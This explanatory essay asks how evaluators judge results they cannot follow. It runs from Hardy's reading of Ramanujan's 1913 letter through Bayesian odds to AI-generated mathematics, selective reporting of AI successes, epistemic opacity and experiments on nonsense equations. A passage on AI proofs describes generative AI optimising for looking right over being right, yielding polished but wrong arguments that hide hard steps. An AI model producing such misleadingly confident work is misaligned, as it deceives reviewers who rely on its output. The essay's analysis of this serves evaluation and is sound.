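# Can impressive AI results mislead evaluators who do not understand the method?

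## Hardy, Ramanujan's letter and what an evaluator gives credit for

People often have to judge work they cannot follow, as when a reviewer gets a proof from outside their field or an investor watches a program perform without seeing its code. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this common, because even the builders of large AI systems cannot fully understand how the systems work, and outsiders usually see the finished product without the failures that came before it. People may then believe too much because a result is impressive, or too little because they distrust a strange method.

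An evaluator is anyone who must decide how much credit something deserves, such as a reviewer, funder, investor, journalist or member of the public. The result is what the evaluator sees, such as a theorem, a test score, a prediction or a program. The method is the process that produced the result, including the human help, the data and the failed attempts. A result or method is opaque to an evaluator who cannot follow its workings, whether because someone hides them or because they are too long or technical, so the same proof can be opaque to a banker and clear to a specialist. Over-crediting means believing more about a result, or the system behind it, than the evidence supports. Under-crediting means believing less, for instance because the method looks odd or turns out to be simple.

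Both errors turn up in a case from long before computers, and enough of the letters survive to follow it closely.

### The letter of January 1913

On 16 January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, an accounts clerk at the Madras Port Trust who had failed his college examinations, wrote to G. H. Hardy, a mathematician at Trinity College, Cambridge. His letters to Hardy contained about 120 theorems without proofs. In a 1936 Harvard lecture, the first in his book *Ramanujan* (Hardy, 1940), Hardy quoted fifteen of them and asked the audience to imagine how an ordinary professional mathematician would react to such a letter from a stranger.

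Hardy looked first for anything he recognised. Formula (1.8), in the lecture's numbering, seemed vaguely familiar, and was a formula of Laplace's that Jacobi had proved. L. J. Rogers had printed (1.9) in 1907. Hardy himself had proved results rather like (1.7). Definite integrals were his speciality, so he tried to prove (1.5) and (1.6) and succeeded, with more trouble than he had expected. On the whole the integrals impressed him least. Four formulas for infinite series intrigued him more, because they suggested that Ramanujan had much more general theorems and was holding them back.

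The next group was on another level. An expert could see roughly where (1.13) came from, but (1.10) to (1.12) "defeated me completely", Hardy said. They concern continued fractions, which are fractions whose denominators contain further fractions without end. Formula (1.11) reads:

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) · e^(2π/5)

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides begin 0.998136, but the calculation doesn't show why the square root of 5 appears or how anyone would think to look for such an equation.

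Hardy thought a single look at these three formulas was enough to tell that only a mathematician of the highest class could have written them down. He argued that they had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also concluded that Ramanujan must be honest, since "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". The strength of this reasoning depends on how often a false formula, or a fraud, would look equally good.

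Hardy's account calls for some caution, because he was speaking 23 years after the event about a man he regarded as his own discovery, and he admitted that he could not be impartial. The excitement is well attested, though. *Who Was Ramanujan?* (Wolfram, 2016) quotes Bertrand Russell, who found Hardy and his collaborator J. E. Littlewood "in a state of wild excitement" the day after they read the letter, believing they had found a second Newton.

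### What Hardy asked for

Hardy acted on his opinion of Ramanujan before he had seen any proof from him. According to *Hardy to Ramanujan*, a page from the Institute of Mathematical Sciences (IMSc) in Chennai, he wrote to the India Office on 3 February about bringing Ramanujan to Cambridge. His reply to Ramanujan on 8 February was much more guarded. *8th February*, a page in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive at St Andrews, quotes the opening, where Hardy wrote that before he could judge the work properly, it was "essential that I should see proofs of some of your assertions". He sorted the results into three classes: those already known or easy to deduce from known theorems, those that were new but more curious than important, and those that appeared to be both new and important.

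As Wolfram points out, the only claims Hardy immediately put in the top class were about counting prime numbers. Those were the ones that turned out to be wrong. Hardy had hedged, though, adding that "almost everything depends on the precise rigour of the methods of proof".

Ramanujan did not send the proofs. He answered on 27 February that Hardy would not be able to follow his methods from a single letter. "Verify the results I give", he wrote instead, as printed in Hardy's obituary notice *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), and if they agreed with Hardy's own, Hardy should grant that there might be some truth in the foundations. Ramanujan was most pleased by the results Hardy classed as already known, because their match with established theorems was evidence that his unorthodox method worked. Littlewood wondered whether the reticence came from a fear of theft. Ramanujan (1913) replied in *S.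 Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* that the suggestion pained him, and that he was diffident about explaining his method because it was novel.

When Ramanujan did send an outline of a proof, Hardy went through it step by step in a later letter, *Hardy to Ramanujan*, and asked for a version "written out completely". He accepted some steps and believed one was false, though he could not produce a counterexample offhand. He wrote that, with so many gaps in the work on primes, it was "no wonder that the result is wrong". In the same letter he said he had "no reason at all" to doubt that the results on continued fractions and elliptic functions were perfectly correct, though he still had not seen proofs of them.

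There was a good reason to treat the two subjects differently, even though it looks inconsistent. Hardy and Littlewood had recently seen how misleading numerical evidence about primes can be. Mathematicians had long used a function called the logarithmic integral to estimate how many primes lie below a given number. The estimate was too high in every case anyone had worked out, and Gauss thought it very probable that it always would be. The tables Hardy cited in his lecture showed no exception up to a billion. Yet Littlewood had proved in 1912, the year before the letter, that the estimate is too low infinitely often. A statement about primes could therefore pass every test anyone could run and still be false. An exact equation like (1.11) is easier to test, because if it is false, calculating a few more decimal places will usually show it.

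### What checking found

Of the fifteen theorems in the lecture, one was false and one was misleading. Mathematicians had verified the other thirteen by 1936, and Rogers and G. N. Watson had found proofs of the three that Hardy could not prove. Hardy called those three extremely difficult, so he had been right to rank them as deeper than the formulas he could prove.

The false one, (1.14), says that the coefficient of x^n in the series for 1/(1 − 2x + 2x^4 − 2x^9 + …) is the whole number nearest to

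(1/4n) · (cosh π√n − (sinh π√n)/(π√n))

The rule gives the right answer for every n from 1 to 10 (2, 4, 8, 14, 24 and so on), so an evaluator checking small cases would have accepted it. For larger n, the approximation is not close enough to guarantee that the nearest whole number is the right answer. Hardy wrote "This is quite untrue" under the rule in the obituary. He also called it one of the most fruitful statements Ramanujan ever made, because it led to all their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of whole numbers.

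The misleading formula, (1.15), estimates how many numbers in a range are squares or sums of two squares. It is literally true, but Ramanujan believed its complicated integral was very accurate, when it is no better than a simpler expression that Edmund Landau had already found in 1908.

The claims about primes failed in a more instructive way. Ramanujan said that his formula would count the primes up to 100 million with usually no error and sometimes an error of 1 or 2, and that the error would stay small however far one went. Hardy compared a form of the formula, equivalent to Ramanujan's for this purpose, with the tables. At 100 million it is 97 too high. At a billion Hardy had it 23 too low, but the old hand count in his table was 56 primes short. The true count is 50,847,534, so the formula is 79 too low. This is very accurate, but less accurate than Ramanujan claimed, and mathematicians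 have proved that the error does not stay within any fixed limit. The checks that Ramanujan reported were at 50, 300 and 1,000, where the formula was off by 0.2 or less.

Then there is novelty. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best Indian work was rediscovery. Ramanujan had seen three or four good books and read no French or German, so this takes little away from him. It takes a good deal away from the work as a contribution to mathematics. (Something similar happened in the 1970s with AM, a computer program that arrived at a class of numbers Ramanujan had studied decades earlier.)

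Thirteen out of fifteen does not measure Ramanujan's success rate, because he had chosen what to send from his notebooks, and Hardy then chose fifteen examples that he considered fairly representative, none of which is a formula for counting primes. Littlewood raised a related doubt in his 1929 review of Ramanujan's collected papers, reprinted in *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1963). He called the beauty and singularity of the results uncanny, but asked whether they were any odder than one would expect "things selected for oddity to be".

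### Five things to credit

"Was Hardy right about the letter?" has no single answer, because an evaluator can give credit for at least five different things:

1. The result is correct.
2. The result is new.
3. The result is important.
4. The method that its producers describe is the one that produced it.
5. The person or program behind it could do as well again on other problems.

Hardy's reply of 8 February already separated novelty from importance, and his request for proofs dealt with correctness. He was much less curious about the method. Ramanujan's Indian biographers reported him saying that the goddess of Namakkal inspired the formulas in dreams, but Hardy dismissed this. Littlewood thought Ramanujan worked by analogy and from numerical examples, perhaps without a clear idea of what a proof was. If a significant piece of reasoning and the rest of the evidence made Ramanujan certain,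 he looked no further. Hardy could have found out more, since he saw Ramanujan almost every day for several years. But he hardly asked, and later said it had seemed ridiculous to worry Ramanujan about old theorems when he was bringing him half a dozen new ones most days. As a result, some of the early work is still obscure, and nobody knows for certain what Ramanujan discovered himself and what he learned from books.

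Whether a success will carry over to other problems is the hardest of the five to judge from a finished result. Ramanujan had a real and lasting gift for formulas, which Hardy thought nobody of his time could match. But it did not carry over to the primes, which Hardy called Ramanujan's one great failure. (Littlewood thought that, for originality, the same work showed Ramanujan's deepest insight, but he agreed that it was quite wrong about the errors.) Ramanujan's failure with the primes was a poor guide too. During the work on partitions, he kept insisting that there must be a formula whose error stayed within a fixed limit. He had been wrong to make the same kind of claim about primes, but this time he was right, and Littlewood called that insistence his most important contribution to the theorem. Five terms of the final formula were enough to give the number of partitions of 200, which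 is 3,972,999,029,388.

M. J. M. Hill, a London professor who saw some of Ramanujan's work before Hardy did, was right about the mathematics as stated but wrong about Ramanujan. Writing from University College London (1912), Hill said that Ramanujan had fallen into the pitfalls of divergent series (infinite sums that settle on no finite value) and that the three sums he had been shown all came to infinity. One of Ramanujan's claims was that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12. That is wrong as ordinary addition, and Hill was right to say so. Mathematicians can soundly assign the value −1/12 to the series using the zeta function, but nothing Hill had seen explained this. He allowed that Ramanujan had some ability, but concluded that he had "got on to wrong lines" and recommended some books. This is an ordinary kind of under-crediting, in which an evaluator lets a strange-looking result count against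 everything else its author might be able to do.

Gilbert Walker, head of the Meteorological Department in India and a former mathematics lecturer at Trinity, handled his own ignorance better. In *Gilbert T. Walker to Francis Dewsbury*, he told the University of Madras that he had not specialised in these branches and could not reliably estimate Ramanujan's abilities. He still recommended a few years of funding, and suggested that the university write to Hardy. Walker knew enough to decide whether to pay a clerk to do mathematics for a while, which was an easier question than whether the theorems were true, and he could leave the theorems to someone competent to judge them.

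Hardy disliked awe for its own sake. He told the Harvard audience that there was no need "to manufacture mystery" about Ramanujan, and that the last thing he wanted was for them to exclaim "here is something unintelligible". His 1940 essay, reprinted with notes in *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019), attributes the popular reputation of mathematics largely to "ignorance and confusion". Yet his own confidence in the three continued fractions began with his failure to prove them. That failure differed from a layperson's incomprehension because Hardy was an expert who had tried to prove them, had just proved two of the other formulas in the same letter, and knew what an ordinary hard theorem felt like.

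## When failing to understand a result is a reason to believe it

Hardy's argument for the continued fractions was about probability, though he put no numbers in it. He had two explanations for the letter, that a great mathematician had written it or that a fraud had, and he asked which would more often lead to formulas like these. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the same comparison with numbers. In its odds form it reads:

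odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however striking it is.

Elsewhere in the same lecture, Hardy reasoned this way about Ramanujan's religion. He thought that if the Archbishop of Canterbury told one man that he believed in God and another that he didn't, the denial was probably true. An archbishop has excellent reasons to profess belief whether or not he believes, and it is hard to see why he would deny it unless he meant it. Hardy likewise put the odds at 100 to 1 that Ramanujan, a strict Brahmin, meant it when he said he had no definite beliefs. But the remark Hardy remembered was that all religions seemed to Ramanujan more or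 less equally true, and a devout man might say that too. A likelihood ratio can mislead if it leaves out an explanation like this one.

### The letter in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 10,000 strangers who send astonishing formulas to a professor, one is a great mathematician and the rest are frauds. Before the professor reads anything, the odds that the writer is a great mathematician are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that a great mathematician has a 0.5 chance of sending formulas like Ramanujan's, and a fraud has a 1 in 10 million chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5 million, so reading such formulas raises the odds to about 500 to 1 that the writer is a great mathematician.

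Now suppose that convincing fakes are easy to make, and a fraud succeeds 1 time in 100. A great mathematician is as likely as before to write the same letter, but the ratio is only 50 and the odds are about 1 to 200. To restore the earlier odds, the professor needs an independent check, a test that doesn't rely on the word, data or explanation of whoever sent the formulas. If genuine formulas always pass and a fake passes 1 time in 100,000, the odds return to about 500 to 1.

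| Evidence | Chance if the writer is great | Chance if a fraud | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 9,999 |
| The letter, if good fakes are rare | 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 5,000,000 | about 500 to 1 |
| The letter, if good fakes are common | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 50 | about 1 to 200 |
| The same letter, and then a passed check | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 500 to 1 |

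Failing to understand a result is a reason to believe it only for someone who would probably have understood a fake. Hardy would have expected to recognize most false formulas as false and to prove most ordinary true ones. His confidence depended on something like the 1 in 10 million, which he could not measure and could only judge from his experience of what ordinary mathematicians, cranks and students write. A banker would be baffled by any page of continued fractions, true or false, so for the banker the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9,999.

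The odds in the table are about the writer, not the formulas. If nine in ten of a great mathematician's unproved formulas are true (another invented figure), the chance that a particular one is true can't be much above 0.9, however sure the professor is about the writer. Ramanujan, for example, was a great mathematician, but his claims about primes were wrong.

Checks for correctness also can't detect the thieves Hardy mentioned, because someone who copied the formulas from another person's notebook would pass every such test. The corresponding worry with AI is contamination, where the answer, or most of it, was already in the model's training data.

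### The signal that AI has broken

In 2026 Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the effect of good fakes becoming common in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. He said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal".

Mathematicians use this signal all the time. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, call it a "smell", meaning an expert's first impression of how convincing an argument is before checking any individual step. It has worked reasonably well because people with good mathematical intuition tend to write largely correct proofs, while people without it tend to leave visible signs of trouble. Referees have come to rely on it more as papers in some fields pass a hundred pages and become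 burdensome to check line by line.

Mathematicians have more reason to trust a proof that clearly explains which steps are difficult and which are routine. A single misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but if the author has a clear strategy that resembles earlier successful ones, other mathematicians can probably repair a local mistake.

AI can produce something that looks like such a proof without the ability that writing one used to require. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that generative AI optimises for looking right rather than being right, so it tends to do well on proxies for quality even where the quality is missing. Klowden and Tao give the example of a superficially flawless argument that asserts, partway through, that all odd numbers are prime. Tao also describes a loss that affects correct proofs. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled,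 such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A polished AI proof can make hard steps look as easy as routine ones.

AI has changed the table's column for fakes. Good mathematicians still write good-looking proofs, but now almost anyone else can produce one too. Tao's remark is therefore compatible with most AI proofs being right. If nine in ten were right and all ten looked equally good, an evaluator would be 90% confident in a proof before reading it, and seeing that it was well written would not change that.

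Experiments with software that detects AI writing offer some indirect support. The three detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught most AI-generated proofs, and their detection rates for correct and incorrect proofs differed by only a few percentage points. At a setting that wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, none of them flagged the human proofs that contained errors. So some stylistic marks indicate whether a person or an AI wrote a proof, but they reveal very little about whether the proof is correct. The experiments tested programs, though, and a human expert may notice other things.

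The old signal was wrong in both directions. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a cheering audience in Cambridge, and newspapers reported that the 350-year-old problem had been solved. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. Klowden and Tao point out that mathematicians are also very sceptical of surprising claims, even when every line of the argument turns out to be correct. Hill's reading of Ramanujan's divergent series was an example of such scepticism.

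A well-written proof also used to indicate more than correctness. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how one of them gave a journal a brief opinion in September 2026 on a paper by a prominent author. He came to suspect that AI had generated the whole paper, which carried only a vague disclosure of AI help. He was uneasy because he could no longer presume that someone had thought hard about the subject in order to write the paper. He did not feel deceived, and doubts about correctness did not explain his unease. Hadari and Koberda cite the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that institutions used mathematical text as a signal of both progress and the author's expertise. An evaluator now has to judge the two separately, because an AI-generated paper can contain the same mathematics as one written by a person without being evidence of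 what its named author could do next.

### Failures that go unreported

Selective reporting means showing the successes without saying how many attempts failed. It can do the same damage as better fakes. Return to the original fraud, who produces a convincing letter 1 time in 10 million. Let him try 100,000 times and post only the best attempt. The chance that at least one attempt is good enough is:

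1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.01

This is the same 1 in 100 as in the example with common fakes, so the odds are again about 1 to 200. The fraud is no more skilful than before, but a professor who sees only one letter can't tell whether the faker is skilful or persistent.

A proof that passes a reliable independent check is correct, however many hidden failures came before it. Those failures still matter for estimating how the system will do on the next problem and at what cost, which is the fifth thing an evaluator might give credit for. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions to open problems "a numerator without a denominator".

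Several groups have counted AI's failures as well as its successes, and the success rates vary a great deal. Early in 2026, the language model GPT-5.2 Pro helped to solve one of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a new database of AI attempts on these problems showed success rates of only 1 to 2 per cent. Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose work Adamczewski and Bloom describe, ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in a form a computer could check, and it resolved nine.

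For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 and ran five AI models on them, with a budget of up to $300 for each problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and the other four scored zero. By contrast, Tao reports that at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof, a project that uses research problems whose contributors have never posted the solutions online.

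These rates are compatible because the problems differ so much. First Proof's problems had short proofs that someone already knew. Bloom, who runs the main website of Erdős problems, chose the 68 as the most difficult and interesting that remained, and thought a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models also had to write their solutions in a computer-checkable language, which may hide some correct ideas. Two solutions from such a list are a considerable achievement for one system at $300 a problem. Knowing which problems were attempted also helps evaluators avoid giving the system too little credit, because "3 per cent" sounds feeble without that context.

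The denominator must also fit the claim. Bloom had earlier criticised using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had resisted many attempts. Counting them all as "open problems solved" treats them as equally important.

Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes a related mistake called "standing substitution", in which someone uses a genuine pass on a limited test to justify a stronger claim without new evidence. Jing imagines a historical report whose citations are all real and whose facts are all correct, but whose main causal judgment merely repeats another historian's. The checks were sound, but someone who announces that the report has established a new interpretation is claiming something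 they never tested. Jing's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### When every test agrees and the claim is false

The invented check let a fake through 1 time in 100,000, but in real life someone has to find out that rate, and a long run of agreement can be a poor guide to it. Hardy's favourite illustration was the conjecture that the logarithmic integral always overestimates the number of primes up to a given number, which Littlewood refuted. In the tables, the overestimate grew from 339 at 10 million to 754 at 100 million and 1,701 at a billion, so the conjecture looked safer the further anyone counted.

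Littlewood's proof did not give a number where the estimate fails. In 1933 Stanley Skewes found an upper limit for the first failure, about 10^(10^(10^34)), which Hardy thought was the largest number that had ever served a definite purpose in mathematics. To convey its size, Hardy imagined the universe as a chessboard with protons as the pieces and any swap of two protons as a move. The number of possible games would be something like Skewes's number.

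*Skewes' problem*, a page on the University of Lynchburg's website, explains that Skewes had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are spread. Nobody had proved it until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, did so. Mathematicians have meanwhile found much lower limits by other means, and know that the estimate fails somewhere near 1.4 × 10^316, which is still far beyond any table of primes that anyone could compute.

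Bayes' rule shows why so much data was only weak evidence. The tables could count against the conjecture failing within their range but not beyond it, because a conjecture that failed later would produce the same tables as a true one. Suppose a mathematician began with even odds that the conjecture was true, and thought that a false conjecture had an even chance of failing below a billion. (These numbers are invented too.) A perfect record up to a billion would then raise the odds only to 2 to 1 in its favor.

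According to the theory of primes, the estimate is too high by about √x/log x on average, or roughly 1,500 at a billion, and the actual error swings around this average. Littlewood proved that the swings now and then exceed the average by a factor that grows like log log log x. That function grows very slowly, from about 1.1 at a billion to about 1.9 at 10^316. A mathematician who understands this knows that the tables stop much too early, which nobody could have learned from the tables alone.

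The same kind of evidence can also support a true claim. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, mathematicians had computed trillions of zeros and found every one where Riemann expected it, and he was right. Hardy concluded that in this part of mathematics one can never be sure of the facts without the proof. In other subjects, an evaluator needs some reason to think that a false claim would have failed the tests by now.

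### Belief without insight

Hardy thought that a proof should both convince us of its conclusion and show how a pattern of steps leads to it, and that outside the simplest mathematics we could hardly be convinced without seeing the pattern. He said that nobody could convince himself that 2^127 − 1 is prime except by studying a proof. A laptop can now confirm this in a fraction of a second, and its owner can be quite sure of the answer without having followed any of the steps.

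The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this condition epistemic opacity. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the parts of it that matter for knowledge, a definition that *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes and refines. A process is essentially opaque if human limits mean the person could never know all those parts. Humphreys thought that most of computational science was like this because, in words Durán quotes, "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation behind a simulation, whereas mathematicians often go through a whole proof.

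Durán and Formanek distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A computer may generate and discard steps too fast for anyone to inspect them, and even a complete record may be too long to check. How much these obstacles matter depends on the person. Someone who knows a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints a greeting, so that program is not opaque to them. But even this person would run out of time to justify every step of a large simulation.

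If people could justify a belief only by surveying every step behind it, they would have to give up most results that come from computers. Durán and Formanek think this demand is a mistake. Their view, computational reliabilism, is a version of Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on these terms without knowing any optics. For simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

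- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its output matches the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the result survives changes to the assumptions
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- the knowledge of experts

Each of these is a way to estimate how often something false gets through, which the example assumed. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general.

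Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that a well-designed program, built from separate modules, is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides details on purpose, so that people can use a module without looking inside it. They are right that engineering cannot remove all opacity, but Newman's point is useful to an evaluator because some of AI's opacity is a choice. As Tao notes, the inner workings of proprietary models are corporate secrets, and a company could disclose more of them, along with its failed attempts.

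Humphreys raised a different difficulty. A facial-recognition program that is nearly always right might misidentify one innocent person as a criminal. The error hardly changes the success rate, but it may be serious enough to make people stop trusting the program. I think a very low error rate can justify believing that the program is probably right but still fall far short of justifying an arrest.

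Reliability also depends on the kind of problem. Ramanujan was extremely reliable about continued fractions but unreliable about primes, so a single success rate for all his theorems would have misled Hardy about both. The reliability of new AI systems is hard to estimate because evaluators often have to judge them on problems unlike any in the systems' track records.

Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, do not fit easily with how scientists trust one another. Scientists can question a colleague they rely on and hold her responsible for a mistake, but a good success rate does not let them do either with an AI system.

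Evaluators can ask an opaque system for an explanation, but Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that includes all hundred and their weights is useless to a human reader, and one that mentions only the top two leaves out 98 that might have changed the outcome. He bases his general argument on data compression, where simple counting shows that no method can shorten every string of symbols without losing information. That proves less than he needs, because it does not show that the decisions people care about are among the ones that resist shortening, or that an evaluator needs complete accuracy. But his argument is a good reason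 not to give an explanation much weight just because it is clear.

### Awe and explaining away

Durán and Formanek describe when people would be right to trust what they cannot follow, whereas the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber examines how failing to understand something can lead people to trust it. In *The Guru Effect*, he argues that readers of intellectual gurus too often judge profound what they have failed to grasp. Someone who already trusts an author works at an obscure passage, finds a favourable interpretation and may end up trusting the author more. A solitary reader does this slowly and may become wary instead. Among other admirers, he takes their enthusiasm as a sign that his own interpretation has not done justice to the author's genius. Disciples then compete to find the interpretation that shows the author at his best, and their interpretations can be as obscure as the original.

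The mistake in such a group is to count the same evidence more than once. If ten people test a claim independently, and each test has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise by a factor of 10 billion. If only one person tests it and the other nine are persuaded by his reaction, the odds should rise only tenfold.

Hardy nearly fit Sperber's description. He thought more highly of the formulas because he could not understand them, and he shared his excitement with Littlewood. But his case differed in that a calculation can expose a false formula. Admirers of an obscure passage of philosophy have no comparable test and may never find out that they were wrong.

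In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that scientists who use AI risk an illusion of understanding. Researchers whose tool predicts a phenomenon well may believe they understand the phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may also think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool, or think that the tool reflects no point of view. A convenient tool that gives correct answers can create these illusions even if its users are not in awe of it and its method is not obscure. Messeri and Crockett can therefore agree with Durán and Formanek that a reliable process justifies belief in its results. They worry that scientists will mistake justified belief for understanding and stop trying to understand.

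The opposite worry is that people lose respect for a machine as soon as they know how it works. Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, so one person may see intelligence in a machine while another, who has found out its rules, sees none. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote something similar in the 1966 paper that introduced ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the sentences people typed. Once a program is explained in plain language, he said, its magic crumbles and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. Weizenbaum wanted this to happen to ELIZA, which he thought people overrated.

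Later researchers called this the AI effect. Klowden and Tao give the example of chess, which people considered a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanically exploring possible moves. They suggest that the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a human, has also lost its standing now that language models have effectively passed it, and they ask whether people will change the standard again.

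Some of this loss of credit is fair. A chess program's moves are just as strong after someone explains them, but the explanation shows that the method will not write a poem or diagnose an illness, so an evaluator should expect less of it elsewhere. The result itself should not lose credit. A proof found by trying a billion cases is as true as one found through a flash of insight, and may be just as important. The comparison with humans is also unfair, because people compare a machine they can explain with a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose methods nobody has explained in enough detail for him to lose credit in the same way.

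Much of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could give referees a mixture of true and false proofs to measure how often the false ones now convince experts, and they could also measure how reliable a process is. If Sperber is right, readers should rate an obscure text as deeper than a clear one with the same content. If Weizenbaum is right, the same program should impress people less after an explanation. Researchers could partly test whether this lower opinion is fair by asking people to predict how the program will do on new problems and seeing whether the explanation makes their predictions better or worse. But no experiment will settle whether someone who relies on a process without following it has knowledge or only a well-founded belief, or how valuable it is to understand a theorem that is already certain.

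## Experiments on how people judge what they cannot follow

Sperber's claim that obscurity can raise readers' opinion of an author is testable. An experimenter can make one version of a text harder to follow and randomly assign readers to the versions, so that any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the change. Psychologists have tried this with equations, brain science, jargon and long words. The harder version sometimes gets higher ratings and sometimes lower ones.

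### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012) ran one of the simplest of these experiments in *The nonsense math effect*. After moving from pure mathematics to social science, he came to suspect that people were too much in awe of equations. He offered 200 American adults 50 cents each to read the abstracts of two published papers and rate the quality of the research. All reported a postgraduate degree, usually a master's. One paper was about how people in the Torres Strait share the food they catch, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

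Each participant saw one of the two abstracts with an extra sentence at the end. This sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation that Eriksson had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the equation added 4.7 points on average. People's ratings varied so much that this is only about 0.22 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The average also hides large differences between fields:

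| Field of degree | Participants | Average points added by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

People with scientific or mathematical degrees did not rate the abstract higher when it included the equation, but they hardly rated it lower either. The difference of −1.3 is indistinguishable from zero with 69 people and such variable ratings. Anyone who noticed that the equation made no sense had good reason to deduct points, so many of them may have skipped it or assumed that the full paper explained it. The 16 medical graduates were too few to support a conclusion. The effect was no weaker among people who had read over 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson adds that he did not test mathematical training itself,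 and scientists may differ from other graduates in some other way.

The people who gave extra points may have had a good reason. Someone who cannot follow an equation may still believe that papers with equations tend to be more careful. If that is true, the equation is weak evidence of quality for this reader, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, and a slightly higher rating is reasonable. But adding an equation takes an author almost no effort, so the ratio will fall once authors learn that equations raise ratings.

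### Irrelevant brain science

Researchers have tested how neuroscience affects people's judgments much more often than they have tested equations. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also included irrelevant neuroscience.

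One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than when judging their own, which roughly restates the finding. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

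The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience led the novices to rate bad explanations higher, and the students did the same despite their class. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom*, repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from some with no high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. They again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original researchers, they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, but they had hoped for 1,000 participants and may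 have had too few to detect such a difference.

Readers' trouble telling explanations from restatements is more worrying than their weakness for brain scans, and it has little to do with neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some experienced academics rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

Väth and colleagues also report a classroom version, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen rated explanations of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022. The students preferred the good explanation without the neuroscience. But the results varied greatly from year to year, and this preference became clear only after about 400 students had taken part. A single class could easily have given a different result, which is a reason for caution about the 22 students in the original study.

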